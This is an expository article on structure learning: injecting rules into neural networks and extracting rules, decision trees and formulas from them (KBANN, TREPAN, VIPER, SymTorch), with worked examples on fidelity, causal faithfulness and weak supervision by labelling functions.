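# Structure learning for interpretable supervision and for extracting structures from trained deep models

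## Structures, structure learning and the two uses of a learned structure

Structure learning is the part of machine learning that searches for discrete, readable models, such as lists of rules, decision trees, equations and programs. The data can come from the world, as when a scientist looks for an equation that fits measurements. They can also come from a trained neural network, in which case the structure describes what the network does. Researchers also do the reverse, training a network to agree with a given structure. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, trace both practices to the early 1990s. Some groups compiled hand-written rules into networks and refined them on data, while others extracted rules and finite automata from trained networks. In 1994, Jude Shavlik combined the two into one cycle.

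### A network small enough to write down

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, so its output is y = σ(w · x). Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

A small example is a network of two neurons that takes three bits, a, b and c. The first neuron gives each bit a weight of 1 and outputs the sum, h = a + b + c. The second outputs 1 if h is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Together they compute the majority of the three bits.

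People rarely choose weights by hand. They define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's behaviour is from what they want, and a training program changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The supervision target is what the loss compares the network with. It is usually a label, such as the correct answer 1 for the input 110, but it can also be an intermediate value, such as the count that h should hold, or a whole structure.

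A representation is the vector of numbers inside a network that encodes an input at some stage of processing. In the majority network it is the single number h, whose meaning is easy to see. Large networks have thousands of numbers at each stage, and the meaning is usually spread across them. Printing out the numbers in such a distributed representation explains very little, because a single entry means almost nothing on its own, as Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*.

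### Structures and the search for them

A structure, by contrast, is a discrete object made of named parts and explicit rules for combining them, which a person can read and a computer can run or evaluate. Some one-line examples:

- **Rule list:** if the patient has a fever, test for flu; otherwise, if the patient has a cough, take an X-ray; otherwise do nothing.
- **Automaton:** two states, "even" and "odd", and a switch between them at every 1 in a string of bits.
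- **Equation:** F = ma.
- **Program:** sort the list, then return its first item.
- **Causal graph:** rain → wet road → accident, where each arrow marks what would change if someone changed the thing before it.

Ciatto and colleagues similarly call a notation symbolic only if it has a set of symbols, a grammar that can combine them without limit, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. A fixed-length vector has no such grammar, even though its numbers are symbols.

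Structure learning means searching a space of structures for one that fits the data, or a network's behaviour, without being too complex. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the general problem as minimising the average loss on the data plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points that hold the tree's answers. The constant C then sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer leaf. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri gives the same kind of objective for programs. Each grammar rule used to build the program adds a penalty, and the search minimises the total penalty plus the share of wrong predictions. On recordings of laboratory mice, one such search found a program for spotting a "sniff". It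 checks whether two mice are close together and, if they are not, whether their accelerations are similar. This readable program reached an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network.

Finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the work can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which picks the best first question, then the best next one, and never goes back to change a bad choice. Rudin and colleagues compare a greedy tree with an optimised one on a classic test problem. The greedy tree had 16 leaves and was right on 69.4% of new cases, while the optimised tree had 9 leaves and was right on 73.2%. A large or inaccurate structure may therefore be the result of a weak search, and is poor evidence that no compact structure exists.

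### One measure of disagreement, two things to vary

Let f be a network, S a structure and D(f, S) a measure of their disagreement, for instance the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. There are two ways to make D small.

- **Explanation:** hold f fixed and choose S to minimise D(f, S) + λ · complexity(S).
- **Supervision:** hold S fixed and train f to minimise task loss + μ · D(f, S).

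Here λ sets the penalty on complexity, and μ sets the weight of the structure relative to the ordinary task. Ciatto and colleagues call the two directions extraction and injection, treat them as duals, and catalogue 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods. The two formulas only organise such cases, and many methods depart from them. Some never fix λ and instead keep the best structure found at each level of complexity. Some build the structure into the network's architecture and add nothing to the loss. Where D does enter the loss, it usually has to be a graded penalty, because a plain count of disagreements changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights.

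The majority network shows both directions at work. The table sets it beside two candidate rules.

| Input (a b c) | Network | "At least two are 1" | "Copy the first bit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "at least two are 1" agrees with the network on all 8 inputs. "Copy the first bit" is simpler and agrees on 6 of 8. If a rule's score is its error rate plus λ times the number of bits it mentions, and lower is better, the majority rule scores 3λ and the copying rule scores 2/8 + λ. The majority rule is therefore better when λ is below 1/8, and the copying rule is better when λ is between 1/8 and 1/4. Above 1/4, the best rule is "always answer 0", which mentions no bits and agrees on half the inputs. The right λ depends on how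 much error a reader will accept for a simpler rule, which the network does not determine.

The majority rule can also guide training. Suppose a training set has labels for every input except 011 and 100. The majority rule and the first-bit rule both fit all six labels, so a network trained on them could just as well learn to copy the first bit. Adding the term μ · D, with the majority rule as S and D measured on all eight inputs, gives a copying network a penalty of μ/4 and a majority network no penalty. If the trainer measured D only on the six labelled inputs, it would be zero for both networks and the term would have no effect.

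### How to distil a structure from a network

Distillation means fitting a new model, the student, to the answers or internal states of a trained one, the teacher. When the student is a structure, the process is symbolic distillation. Methods differ a good deal in detail but mostly follow the same course:

1. **Choose the kind of structure.** This also fixes what counts as simple. With only "and" and "or", majority needs a formula that repeats some of the bits, such as (a and b) or (c and (a or b)). In a language that allows "at least m of n", it needs a single condition.
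2. **Choose what to query or record.** A query puts a chosen input to the network and records the answer. By the count of Ciatto and colleagues, nearly half of the extraction methods need only such answers and so could in principle work on any predictor. The others read weights or other internal values and suit one type of model.
3. **Search** for structures that reproduce what was recorded.
4. **Simplify**, by cutting parts that add little agreement or by picking a shorter candidate.
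5. **Test fidelity** on inputs that played no part in the search.
6. **Test by intervention:** overwrite an internal value in the network, make the matching change in the structure, and compare the outputs.

If a test fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) present reverse engineering a network as the same kind of loop, in which researchers decompose the network, describe its parts, validate the description and start again if the validation fails.

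*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns much of this recipe into general-purpose software. The program wraps one component of a network, records its inputs and outputs as data run through it, and passes the record to an evolutionary search over formulas. The search returns the best formula at each size, measured by the number of nodes in the formula's tree. The user picks a formula to replace the component and can then train the rest of the network further. In one experiment, the network had learned the motion of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, from a single simulated trajectory. The original network predicted that trajectory best. But the version with formulas had a much lower average error over 200 trajectories with random starting points, both before and after further training, because the formulas left out some of what the network had learned from its one trajectory.

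Rudin and colleagues object to explaining networks this way when the stakes are high. An approximate explanation is sometimes wrong, and a user then cannot tell whether the network or the explanation has failed. A perfect explanation makes the network unnecessary. They would rather learn a readable model directly from the data, which is good advice for tables of meaningful columns, where simple models often predict as well as networks. The advice is less persuasive where direct search fails. If a law combines two unknown functions and there are N candidates for each, a direct search has to cover N² pairs. A network with a separate part for each function reduces this to 2N candidates, because each function can be searched for separately. In the particle simulations of Tan and colleagues, search on the raw data failed to recover the forces, but search on the network's parts succeeded. Learning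 a replacement model also doesn't explain what a network already in use does.

### Fidelity, accuracy and causal faithfulness

Fidelity, which some papers call match accuracy, is the share of inputs on which the structure gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy on the task is the share on which the answers are correct. The two can differ when the network makes mistakes. If a network learned from those six labels to copy the first bit, the description "at least two are 1" has an accuracy of 8 out of 8 but a fidelity of 6 out of 8. "Copy the first bit" has an accuracy of 6 out of 8 and a fidelity of 8 out of 8, and it is the better explanation because it shows the network's fault.

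A fidelity score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to match brackets, then built simplified stand-ins by reducing part of each network's internal vectors to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, a stand-in nearly always gave the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the stand-in's predictions differed considerably. Another simplification differed from the original by doing slightly better on deeply nested brackets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, proposes a more targeted test of an explanation, using inputs where the supposed mechanism still holds and the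 competing shortcuts fail. For distinguishing majority from copying the first bit, those inputs are 011 and 100.

Even a structure with perfect fidelity on every input may not describe how the network reaches its answers. A structure is causally faithful if it also agrees with the network when we change matching internal parts of both, not just their inputs. For example, two different structures can compute the majority of three bits a, b and c. One counts the ones and checks whether there are at least two. The other checks whether a and b agree, and outputs a if they do and c if they don't. Both are right on all eight inputs. If we run the two-neuron network on 000 but overwrite h with 3, its value on 111, the output changes from 0 to 1. The counting structure predicts this, since a count of 3 is a majority. The other structure's only intermediate result is whether a and b agree, which they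 do in both inputs, so if h stood for that result, overwriting it would change nothing. Of the two, only the counting structure describes this network's mechanism.

Tests of this kind, the best known of which are interchange interventions, require more than evidence that information is present. Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's representations, can find information there without showing that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a related safety concern in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two models can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in a readable stand-in does not show that the original model lacks one.

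Several structures may remain possible even after interventions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly and had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every intervention test. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but only up to about four functions. These results come from toy networks, and they grant that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. Identifying the algorithm that a network runs does require one, and passing every intervention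 test is not enough to establish it.

### What each use takes for granted

Explanation requires a compact structure that describes the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct, while supervision requires one that describes the task. Many tasks may not have such a structure. Chaudhuri and colleagues recall that early rule-based AI struggled to capture the world in rules and had no good way to handle raw sensory input.

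Chaudhuri lists the field's two main obstacles as choosing a suitable language to search in and finding the structure in that language. Large language models now help with the search by proposing whole candidate programs. A person who writes the structure by hand avoids the search but still has to choose the language.

D has to cover the inputs and internal parts that matter. If a supervisor measures D only on outputs, the resulting network may match the structure's answers but compute them differently, with no assurance that they will still match on new inputs.

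Finally, a person has to be able to read the result, and a complexity penalty only approximates readability. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) tested several complexity measures and reports that the best model by one measure could rank much lower by another, and that different data sets seemed to need different measures. Barez and colleagues suggest testing readers directly, by comparing how well they predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation.

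When these conditions hold, a readable structure used as a supervision target is easier to inspect and correct than raw labels. Ciatto and colleagues give the example of a rule that grants loans to members of a certain minority whose income is above a threshold. If the threshold is wrong, an auditor can see it, object to it and change one number, and the change applies to every applicant the rule covers. If the same mistake were in a file of a hundred thousand past decisions, someone would have to infer it from the pattern of labels and then relabel each affected case. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which people write small programs that produce the labels, and can read and edit those programs.

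After such a correction, the network normally needs retraining, and a loss term only pushes it towards the new rule. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a stricter method that converts a user's decision tree exactly into a network of the same shape, with a pair of neurons for each question in the tree. With either method, an error in a rule can also affect many cases. A wrong income threshold misleads training about every applicant whose income lies between the wrong figure and the right one, whereas a wrong label misleads it about only one applicant.

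## Readable rules as training signals

The most direct way to train a network with rules is to build the network out of them. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik did this at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s with KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which starts from if-then rules that are roughly right and uses labelled examples to correct them. A later approach, which the software Snorkel made popular, uses rules to label the training data without changing the network's design.

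### Turning rules into weights

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (KBANN), Towell and Shavlik (1994) give every fact in the rules an input unit, every intermediate conclusion a hidden unit and every final conclusion an output unit. The fixed function σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum minus a threshold called the bias. Its output is near 1 when z is large and near 0 when z is very negative. For a rule with P positive conditions, they set the weight of each positive condition to 4, the weight of each negated condition to −4, and the bias to (P − ½) × 4.

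Take the rule "A, if B and C and D and not E". It has three positive conditions, so the bias is 10.

| Case | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D true; E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B, C true; D, E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C, D, E all true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |

The unit is active only when the rule applies. An "or" unit works the same way but with a bias of 2, so one true condition is enough to activate it. When a conclusion has two rules with several conditions each, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and joins the two with an "or". If all the conditions fed a single unit, a mix of conditions from both rules could activate it even when neither rule applies.

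The network now gives the same answers as the rules, but it cannot use anything the rules leave out. KBANN therefore adds inputs for other features that an expert thinks relevant, adds zero-weight links so that neighbouring layers are fully connected, and shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights to reduce error, then trains the whole network on the labelled examples.

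The rules serve only as a starting point here, and the loss has no term that penalizes departing from them. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty for moving weights away from their initial values, which would serve as μ · D, but they left it out of their experiments.

### Reading the rules back out

After training, the weights are no longer just fours and zeros. The obvious way to recover rules is to list every combination of conditions that pushes a unit over its bias, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of links. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) tried a reduced version of this method on a network for recognising DNA sequences and got 322 rules.

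Their own method uses the fact that many links into a unit end up with similar weights. Conditions with the same weight are interchangeable, so only the number of true conditions matters, and the rule naturally takes the form "at least M of these N conditions are true".

Suppose a unit has a bias of 11 and seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. The method goes through these steps:

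1. **Group** links with similar weights, and replace each weight by its group's average.
2. **Drop** groups that cannot matter. One strong link plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is below the bias, and two strong links alone give 12.2, which is above it. The weak links never change the outcome. The method also sets each group's input to zero on the training examples, and drops the group if no unit's answer changes.
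3. **Retrain** the biases with the weights frozen, to make up for the changes so far.
4. **Write** the rule and simplify it. Here it becomes "true if at least 2 of the 3 strong conditions hold".

The method assumes that every unit is either nearly on or nearly off, and that each unit keeps its meaning during training. If a unit's meaning changed, the old names of the intermediate conclusions would be misleading in the new rules. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that units usually kept their meanings, although they cite other work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

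### The promoter experiment

Their main test was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase binds. The data set had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 DNA letters long. A colleague had drawn 14 rules from the biological literature. They require the right letters at two contact sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and a suitable "conformation", or twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, which gave them an accuracy of 50%.

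The catalogue entry for the data, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1987), lists the errors from a 1990 test in which each method trained on 105 sequences and classified the one left out:

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-made procedure | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
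| Decision tree | 19 |

KBANN's lead of four sequences over the ordinary network is small, but it also needed fewer training examples, which is better evidence. In Towell and Shavlik's later tests, KBANN came within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 training examples, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's with very small training sets, and about four points lower with 80 examples.

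Rules helped most when training data was scarce. A related problem, with 3,190 examples, was to find the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA. KBANN was again far ahead with little data but ended two points behind the ordinary network on the largest training set. The rules for this problem were sparse, and Towell and Shavlik also suggest that they may have kept the network from finding a better, different solution.

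They also tested which part of the rules helped. A network with KBANN's layout but random weights did no better than an ordinary network. An ordinary network wired mainly to the inputs that the rules mention did better, but worse than KBANN. The full benefit required both the layout and the weights.

Nine extracted rules replaced about 3,000 links, and none of them used conformation. The extracted rules were also less strict than the originals. One original rule required six particular letters at the site 35 positions before the gene, whereas one extracted rule required any three out of five. Towell and Shavlik report a fidelity of 99% for promoters and 93% for the cutting sites on the training examples.

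Agreement was lower than those averages when the networks were wrong. The extracted rules matched only 10% of the promoter network's wrong answers and 31% of the wrong answers for the cutting sites. The 10% is a rough figure because there were few such errors among the promoter training examples. Still, rules like these are a poor guide to a network's mistakes, which people reading them often want to find.

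This was the first time that rules were put into a network, changed by training, and extracted again. It is less clear how much of the improvement needed a network. Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* removed the conformation condition from the original rules and allowed two mismatches in each remaining pattern. Without any training, these rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly.

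That is slightly unfair to KBANN, because both changes drew on findings from earlier learning experiments, and Ortega chose the number two after looking at all 106 sequences. But when Ortega had a program choose the number of mismatches from 85 training examples, the resulting rules classified 92.5% of new sequences correctly, the same as KBANN with 80 training examples. On this problem, learning one whole number did about as well as training a network. The original rules and the M-of-N form seem to account for most of the accuracy.

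### The logic round trip in 2026

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie started the cycle with a trained network instead. They fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, an approach that goes back to TREPAN, the extraction method that Shavlik's group developed after KBANN. Each path through the tree became a logical rule, and a compiler turned the rules into a new network whose layers compute "and", "or" and comparisons such as "greater than 16". The new network can only give answers that the rules support.

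On 569 breast tumour cases, the original network was right 94% of the time and the full set of 14 rules 89%. Removing three rules raised the accuracy to 92%, and a set of four rules, chosen by their average contribution to the predictions, also reached 92%. On a survey-based diabetes data set, the network was right 77% of the time, all 31 rules 72% and the best eight 73%.

In the translation that the paper calls exact, only the step from tree to rules is exact. The tree approximates the network, and the accuracy figures don't show how closely. A network that is right on 94% of cases and rules that are right on 92% could agree on anywhere from 86% to 98% of cases.

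Alsowail and colleagues also left out the last stage. They kept the compiled rules fixed and did not train the new network further. Their comparison layers return exactly 0 or 1, which gives no useful gradient for adjusting a threshold such as 16, so training would first need a smoother version of these layers. KBANN's soft units were less exact but could learn, which was the reason for putting the rules into a network.

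### Rules that vote on unlabelled data

KBANN needs correct labels to repair its rules, and these are often expensive to collect. *Data Programming* (2016) proposed producing the labels with rules instead, which it calls labelling functions. Each labelling function is a short program that votes yes or no on an example, or abstains. To find married couples in news text, one function might vote yes whenever the word "married" appears between two names. It will sometimes be wrong, for instance about a couple who postponed the wedding.

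Snorkel, an open-source system, runs many such functions over unlabelled data and combines their votes in a label model, which produces a probability for each label. An ordinary network then trains on those probabilities. The network can use features that the functions don't use, so it can also classify examples on which every function abstains.

*The Word is Mightier than the Label*, a 2021 paper on learning from such rules, sets out a simple label model. Each rule has two unknown numbers, the share of examples it votes on and the share of its votes that are correct. The model assumes that yes and no labels are equally common and that, given the true label, the rules make errors independently of one another. Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the observed votes most probable.

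The accuracy of rules can be estimated without true labels from how often the rules agree. Suppose three independent rules always vote and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The 90% and 80% rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of examples. The other two pairs agree on 66% and 62%.

To work backwards, write αᵢ for the accuracy of rule i, and let cᵢⱼ be twice the agreement rate of rules i and j, minus 1. If the rules are independent, cᵢⱼ = (2αᵢ − 1)(2αⱼ − 1). The three agreement rates give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

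(2α₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which gives α₁ = 0.9, as it should. An accuracy of 0.1 would fit equally well, with every other rule reversed too, so the method has to assume that the rules are mostly better than guessing.

### Copies that count twice

Independence is a strong assumption, because people write a rule and then a slightly stricter version of it, or several people search the same dictionary. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a developer who wrote each rule twice, once for the words in a sentence and once for their dictionary forms. The two forms were often identical, and the duplication significantly damaged the results.

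A small case shows why. Three rules are each right 70% of the time, and two of them are copies. On some example the copies vote 1 and the third rule votes 0. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a model that treats all three as independent computes the odds of a 1 as

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3,

or a probability of 0.7. Counting the copies once gives (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 1, or a probability of 0.5. There is one piece of evidence on each side, and the right answer is that nobody knows.

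That calculation assumes that the accuracies are known. The error gets much worse if the label model has to estimate them. The copies agree on every example, and each agrees with the third rule on 58%. From these rates, the formula above gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third rule an accuracy of 58%. The model would then assign a probability of 100% to the label being 1. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, because two perfect rules and a third that is right 58% of the time would produce the same pattern of votes.

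A fourth rule, independent of the others and also right 70% of the time, breaks the tie. Without one of the copies, the remaining three rules give the correct estimate of 70% each. Two independent rules of that accuracy should agree on 58% of examples, but the copies agree on all of them, which shows that they are not independent.

Structure learning does this for every pair of rules at once. It searches for a graph with a line between any two rules that still depend on each other when the true label is held fixed. Bach and colleagues take the rules one at a time and fit a model that predicts each rule's vote from the others' votes, averaging over the unknown label. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and any that stay large become lines in the graph. This again seeks a good fit but penalizes complexity. With 100 rules, it took 15 seconds, while the older method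 took more than 40 minutes to estimate all the possible correlations.

In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) consider all pairs of rules together. They compute the covariance matrix of the rules' votes, which records how each pair varies together, and invert it. If the true label were visible, the inverse would have zeros wherever two rules had no direct link. Because the label is hidden, every rule seems connected to every other. But the hidden label contributes a simple pattern, a matrix built from a single vector. Robust principal component analysis separates that pattern from the few large entries that mark real dependencies.

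To compare four ways of combining the votes, they trained the same final classifier on the labels each one produced. The F1 scores, out of 100, combine the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task | Rules | Majority vote | Independent model | Bach and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bone tumours in X-rays | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
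| Chemicals that cause diseases, in abstracts | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Action or romance, from film plots | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

Adding the dependencies improved on the independent model by between 2.2 and 4.6 points. In earlier tests on three text tasks, Bach and colleagues found an average gain of 1.5 points, with the largest, 2.6, on a task with 233 rules. These gains are useful but modest. On the chemical task, moving from a majority vote to any label model helped about three times as much as adding the dependencies.

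The graphs are also readable. In the tumour task, the method grouped together three rules that measured how sharp the tumour's edge was, and another three that measured the tumour's shape.

The theory supports the method less strongly than the scores do. Varma and colleagues prove that the decomposition has a unique solution if there are at least about 41d² rules, where d is the largest number of dependencies of any rule. None of the four tasks meets this condition. For the tumour task, where d = 3, it requires about 369 rules, and the task had 17. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the recovered graphs may well be right. With only three rules, however, the votes can leave ambiguity, as the example of the copies shows.

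Because the rules are programs, it is sometimes easier to find their dependencies by analysing their source code than by learning them from votes. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a method that infers the structure this way. If two functions read the same input, we can suspect a dependency before either has labelled anything.

By 2025 and 2026, language models could write labelling functions from a description of the task, removing much of the labour that had limited how many people could produce. This probably makes the dependency problem worse, because fifty functions from one model are likely to share that model's blind spots, as fifty functions from one developer would. Their code may also differ more than their votes do. A language model can also label the examples directly, without writing any rules. The remaining reasons to prefer rules are that they take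 little compute to run on millions of examples and that a person can check them.

### When the rules are wrong

How much of the damage from a wrong rule training can repair depends mainly on whether any true labels are available.

Towell and Shavlik tested how well KBANN tolerates faulty rules by deliberately damaging its promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat an ordinary network when there was one irrelevant condition for every two real ones. It also beat the ordinary network with up to 10% of its rules removed. Reversing conditions was much more harmful, and with 30% of them reversed, KBANN did worse than a network that had started with no rules. Towell and Shavlik conclude that it is better to include a doubtful rule than to omit it, but that an absolutely false rule is worse than no rule.

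A bad rule can also prevent a network from learning. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik used an artificial problem whose correct rule was "exactly two of these six conditions hold", and started networks from 15 altered versions of that rule. In seven cases, the network could not learn its training examples. An ordinary network with random weights learned the whole problem from 47% of the data. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad rules would fall back on learning from scratch, but these networks got stuck near the bad rule.

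Labelling functions usually come without true labels to train on, so only disagreement among the rules can expose an error. This works well against an isolated meaningless rule. Bach and colleagues added copies of a random rule to the 33 in their chemical task. The model that treated rules as independent became more confident in the random rule as copies were added, while the model with learned dependencies identified the copies, so they did not outvote the real rules.

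Some errors also disappear in the final training. In *New Algorithms for Programmatic Deep Learning with Applications to Behavior Modeling*, Zhan (2022) trained networks to generate movements in a chosen style, such as basketball players moving at a given speed, using style labels from short programs. When Zhan added random noise to the programs, the networks' consistency with the true style fell roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels, but by less than one per cent for each per cent of labels that changed.

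Mistakes that the rules share are harder to handle than random noise, whose errors differ from rule to rule. If most of the rules make the same mistake, they agree with one another, so the label model assigns them high accuracy and the final network learns the mistake. A modest set of hand-labelled examples or a person who reads the rules can reveal it, but the votes and more unlabelled data cannot.

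## Decision trees and logic programs distilled from a network

Towell and Shavlik could extract rules from a network's weights because KBANN had built the network from rules and most of its units stayed nearly on or nearly off. Ordinary networks lack these properties, so TREPAN, introduced in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), ignores the weights. It feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree to reproduce them. Later researchers did the same with networks that play games and control simulated machines. This is harder because a mistake by the tree changes the inputs it receives next.

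### Growing a tree from queries

A tree learner that works from data alone soon runs short of examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets covers 303 heart patients, of whom about 273 are available for each training run. After four even splits, each node has only about 17 patients left from which to learn the next split. TREPAN can generate more examples because the network can label any input.

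TREPAN keeps a list of nodes that it could still expand and repeats four steps:

1. **Pick a node.** Each node's score is the share of cases that reach it, times the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree. A node that 40% of cases reach, with 5% disagreement, scores 0.02. A node that only 10% reach, with 40% disagreement, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.
2. **Generate queries.** The answers on the path to the node, such as "older than 60", become constraints. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the constraints, and the network labels the result. It considers at least 1,000 examples, real and invented, before it chooses a question.
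3. **Choose a question.** TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N condition. From "2 of a, b", for instance, it can move to "2 of a, b, c" or "3 of a, b, c".
4. **Check the new branches.** If further queries give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases in a branch belong to one class, the branch becomes a leaf. Otherwise it joins the list.

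In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik limited each TREPAN tree to 15 questions and compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from data alone.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
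| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party of a member of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. M-of-N questions are longer than ordinary ones, so counting questions makes TREPAN's trees look smaller than they are. By number of conditions, the two programs' trees were about the same size for heart disease and voting, and TREPAN's was twice as large for promoters. The M-of-N form does not explain the gain in accuracy, because Craven and Shavlik ran a learner that uses M-of-N questions but no network, and it was less accurate than TREPAN on every task.

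TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate an 80-year-old patient with the maximum heart rate of a 20-year-old. The tree may then use up splits matching the network's predictions for such unrealistic patients.

A tree can show a network's faults only where it repeats the network's mistakes. When there are only two classes, the share it repeats can be calculated from its fidelity and the accuracies of the tree and the network. The tree repeats about 83% of the network's mistakes on the voting data but only about 40% on promoters, where it leaves out most of them despite a fidelity of 86%. The 40% is still better than the 10% that Towell and Shavlik found for their extracted promoter rules, though the data sets differ.

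### Imitating a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards by trial and error.

The simplest way to turn a neural policy into a decision tree is to record the network's states and actions and fit a tree to them, but the resulting tree often fails. In pole balancing, for example, a good network keeps the pole almost upright, so the recordings contain hardly any states in which the pole leans far over. When the tree makes a small mistake, the pole leans a little further than it ever did in the recordings. The tree has no relevant examples for this state, so it is likely to make another mistake, and the pole falls.

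An earlier algorithm, DAgger, deals with this drift by letting the student act. The teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have chosen. The student then retrains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary, because it treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the relabelling but resamples the training set, drawing each state s with a probability proportional to

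V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the teacher chooses every action after that. The difference between V(s) and the minimum of Q(s, a) over all actions is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in state s.

Suppose a cart-pole system earns one point for every step the pole stays up, and 100 steps remain.

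| State | V(s) | Q of the worse push | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pole is tipping to the right, and only a push to the right can save it | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| The pole is upright, and the teacher can recover from either push | 100 | 99 | 1 |

If both states appear equally often in the data, the resampled set contains 95 copies of the tipping-pole state for every copy of the upright one. A small tree can't get every state right, so training on this set shifts its errors to the states where they matter least.

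Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show that fidelity, or simple agreement with the original policy, can be misleading. In a long corridor, the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end, where it collects a prize of T. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best one in every state except the turning, but it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere, so its fidelity is lower, yet it collects a prize less than one point smaller than T.

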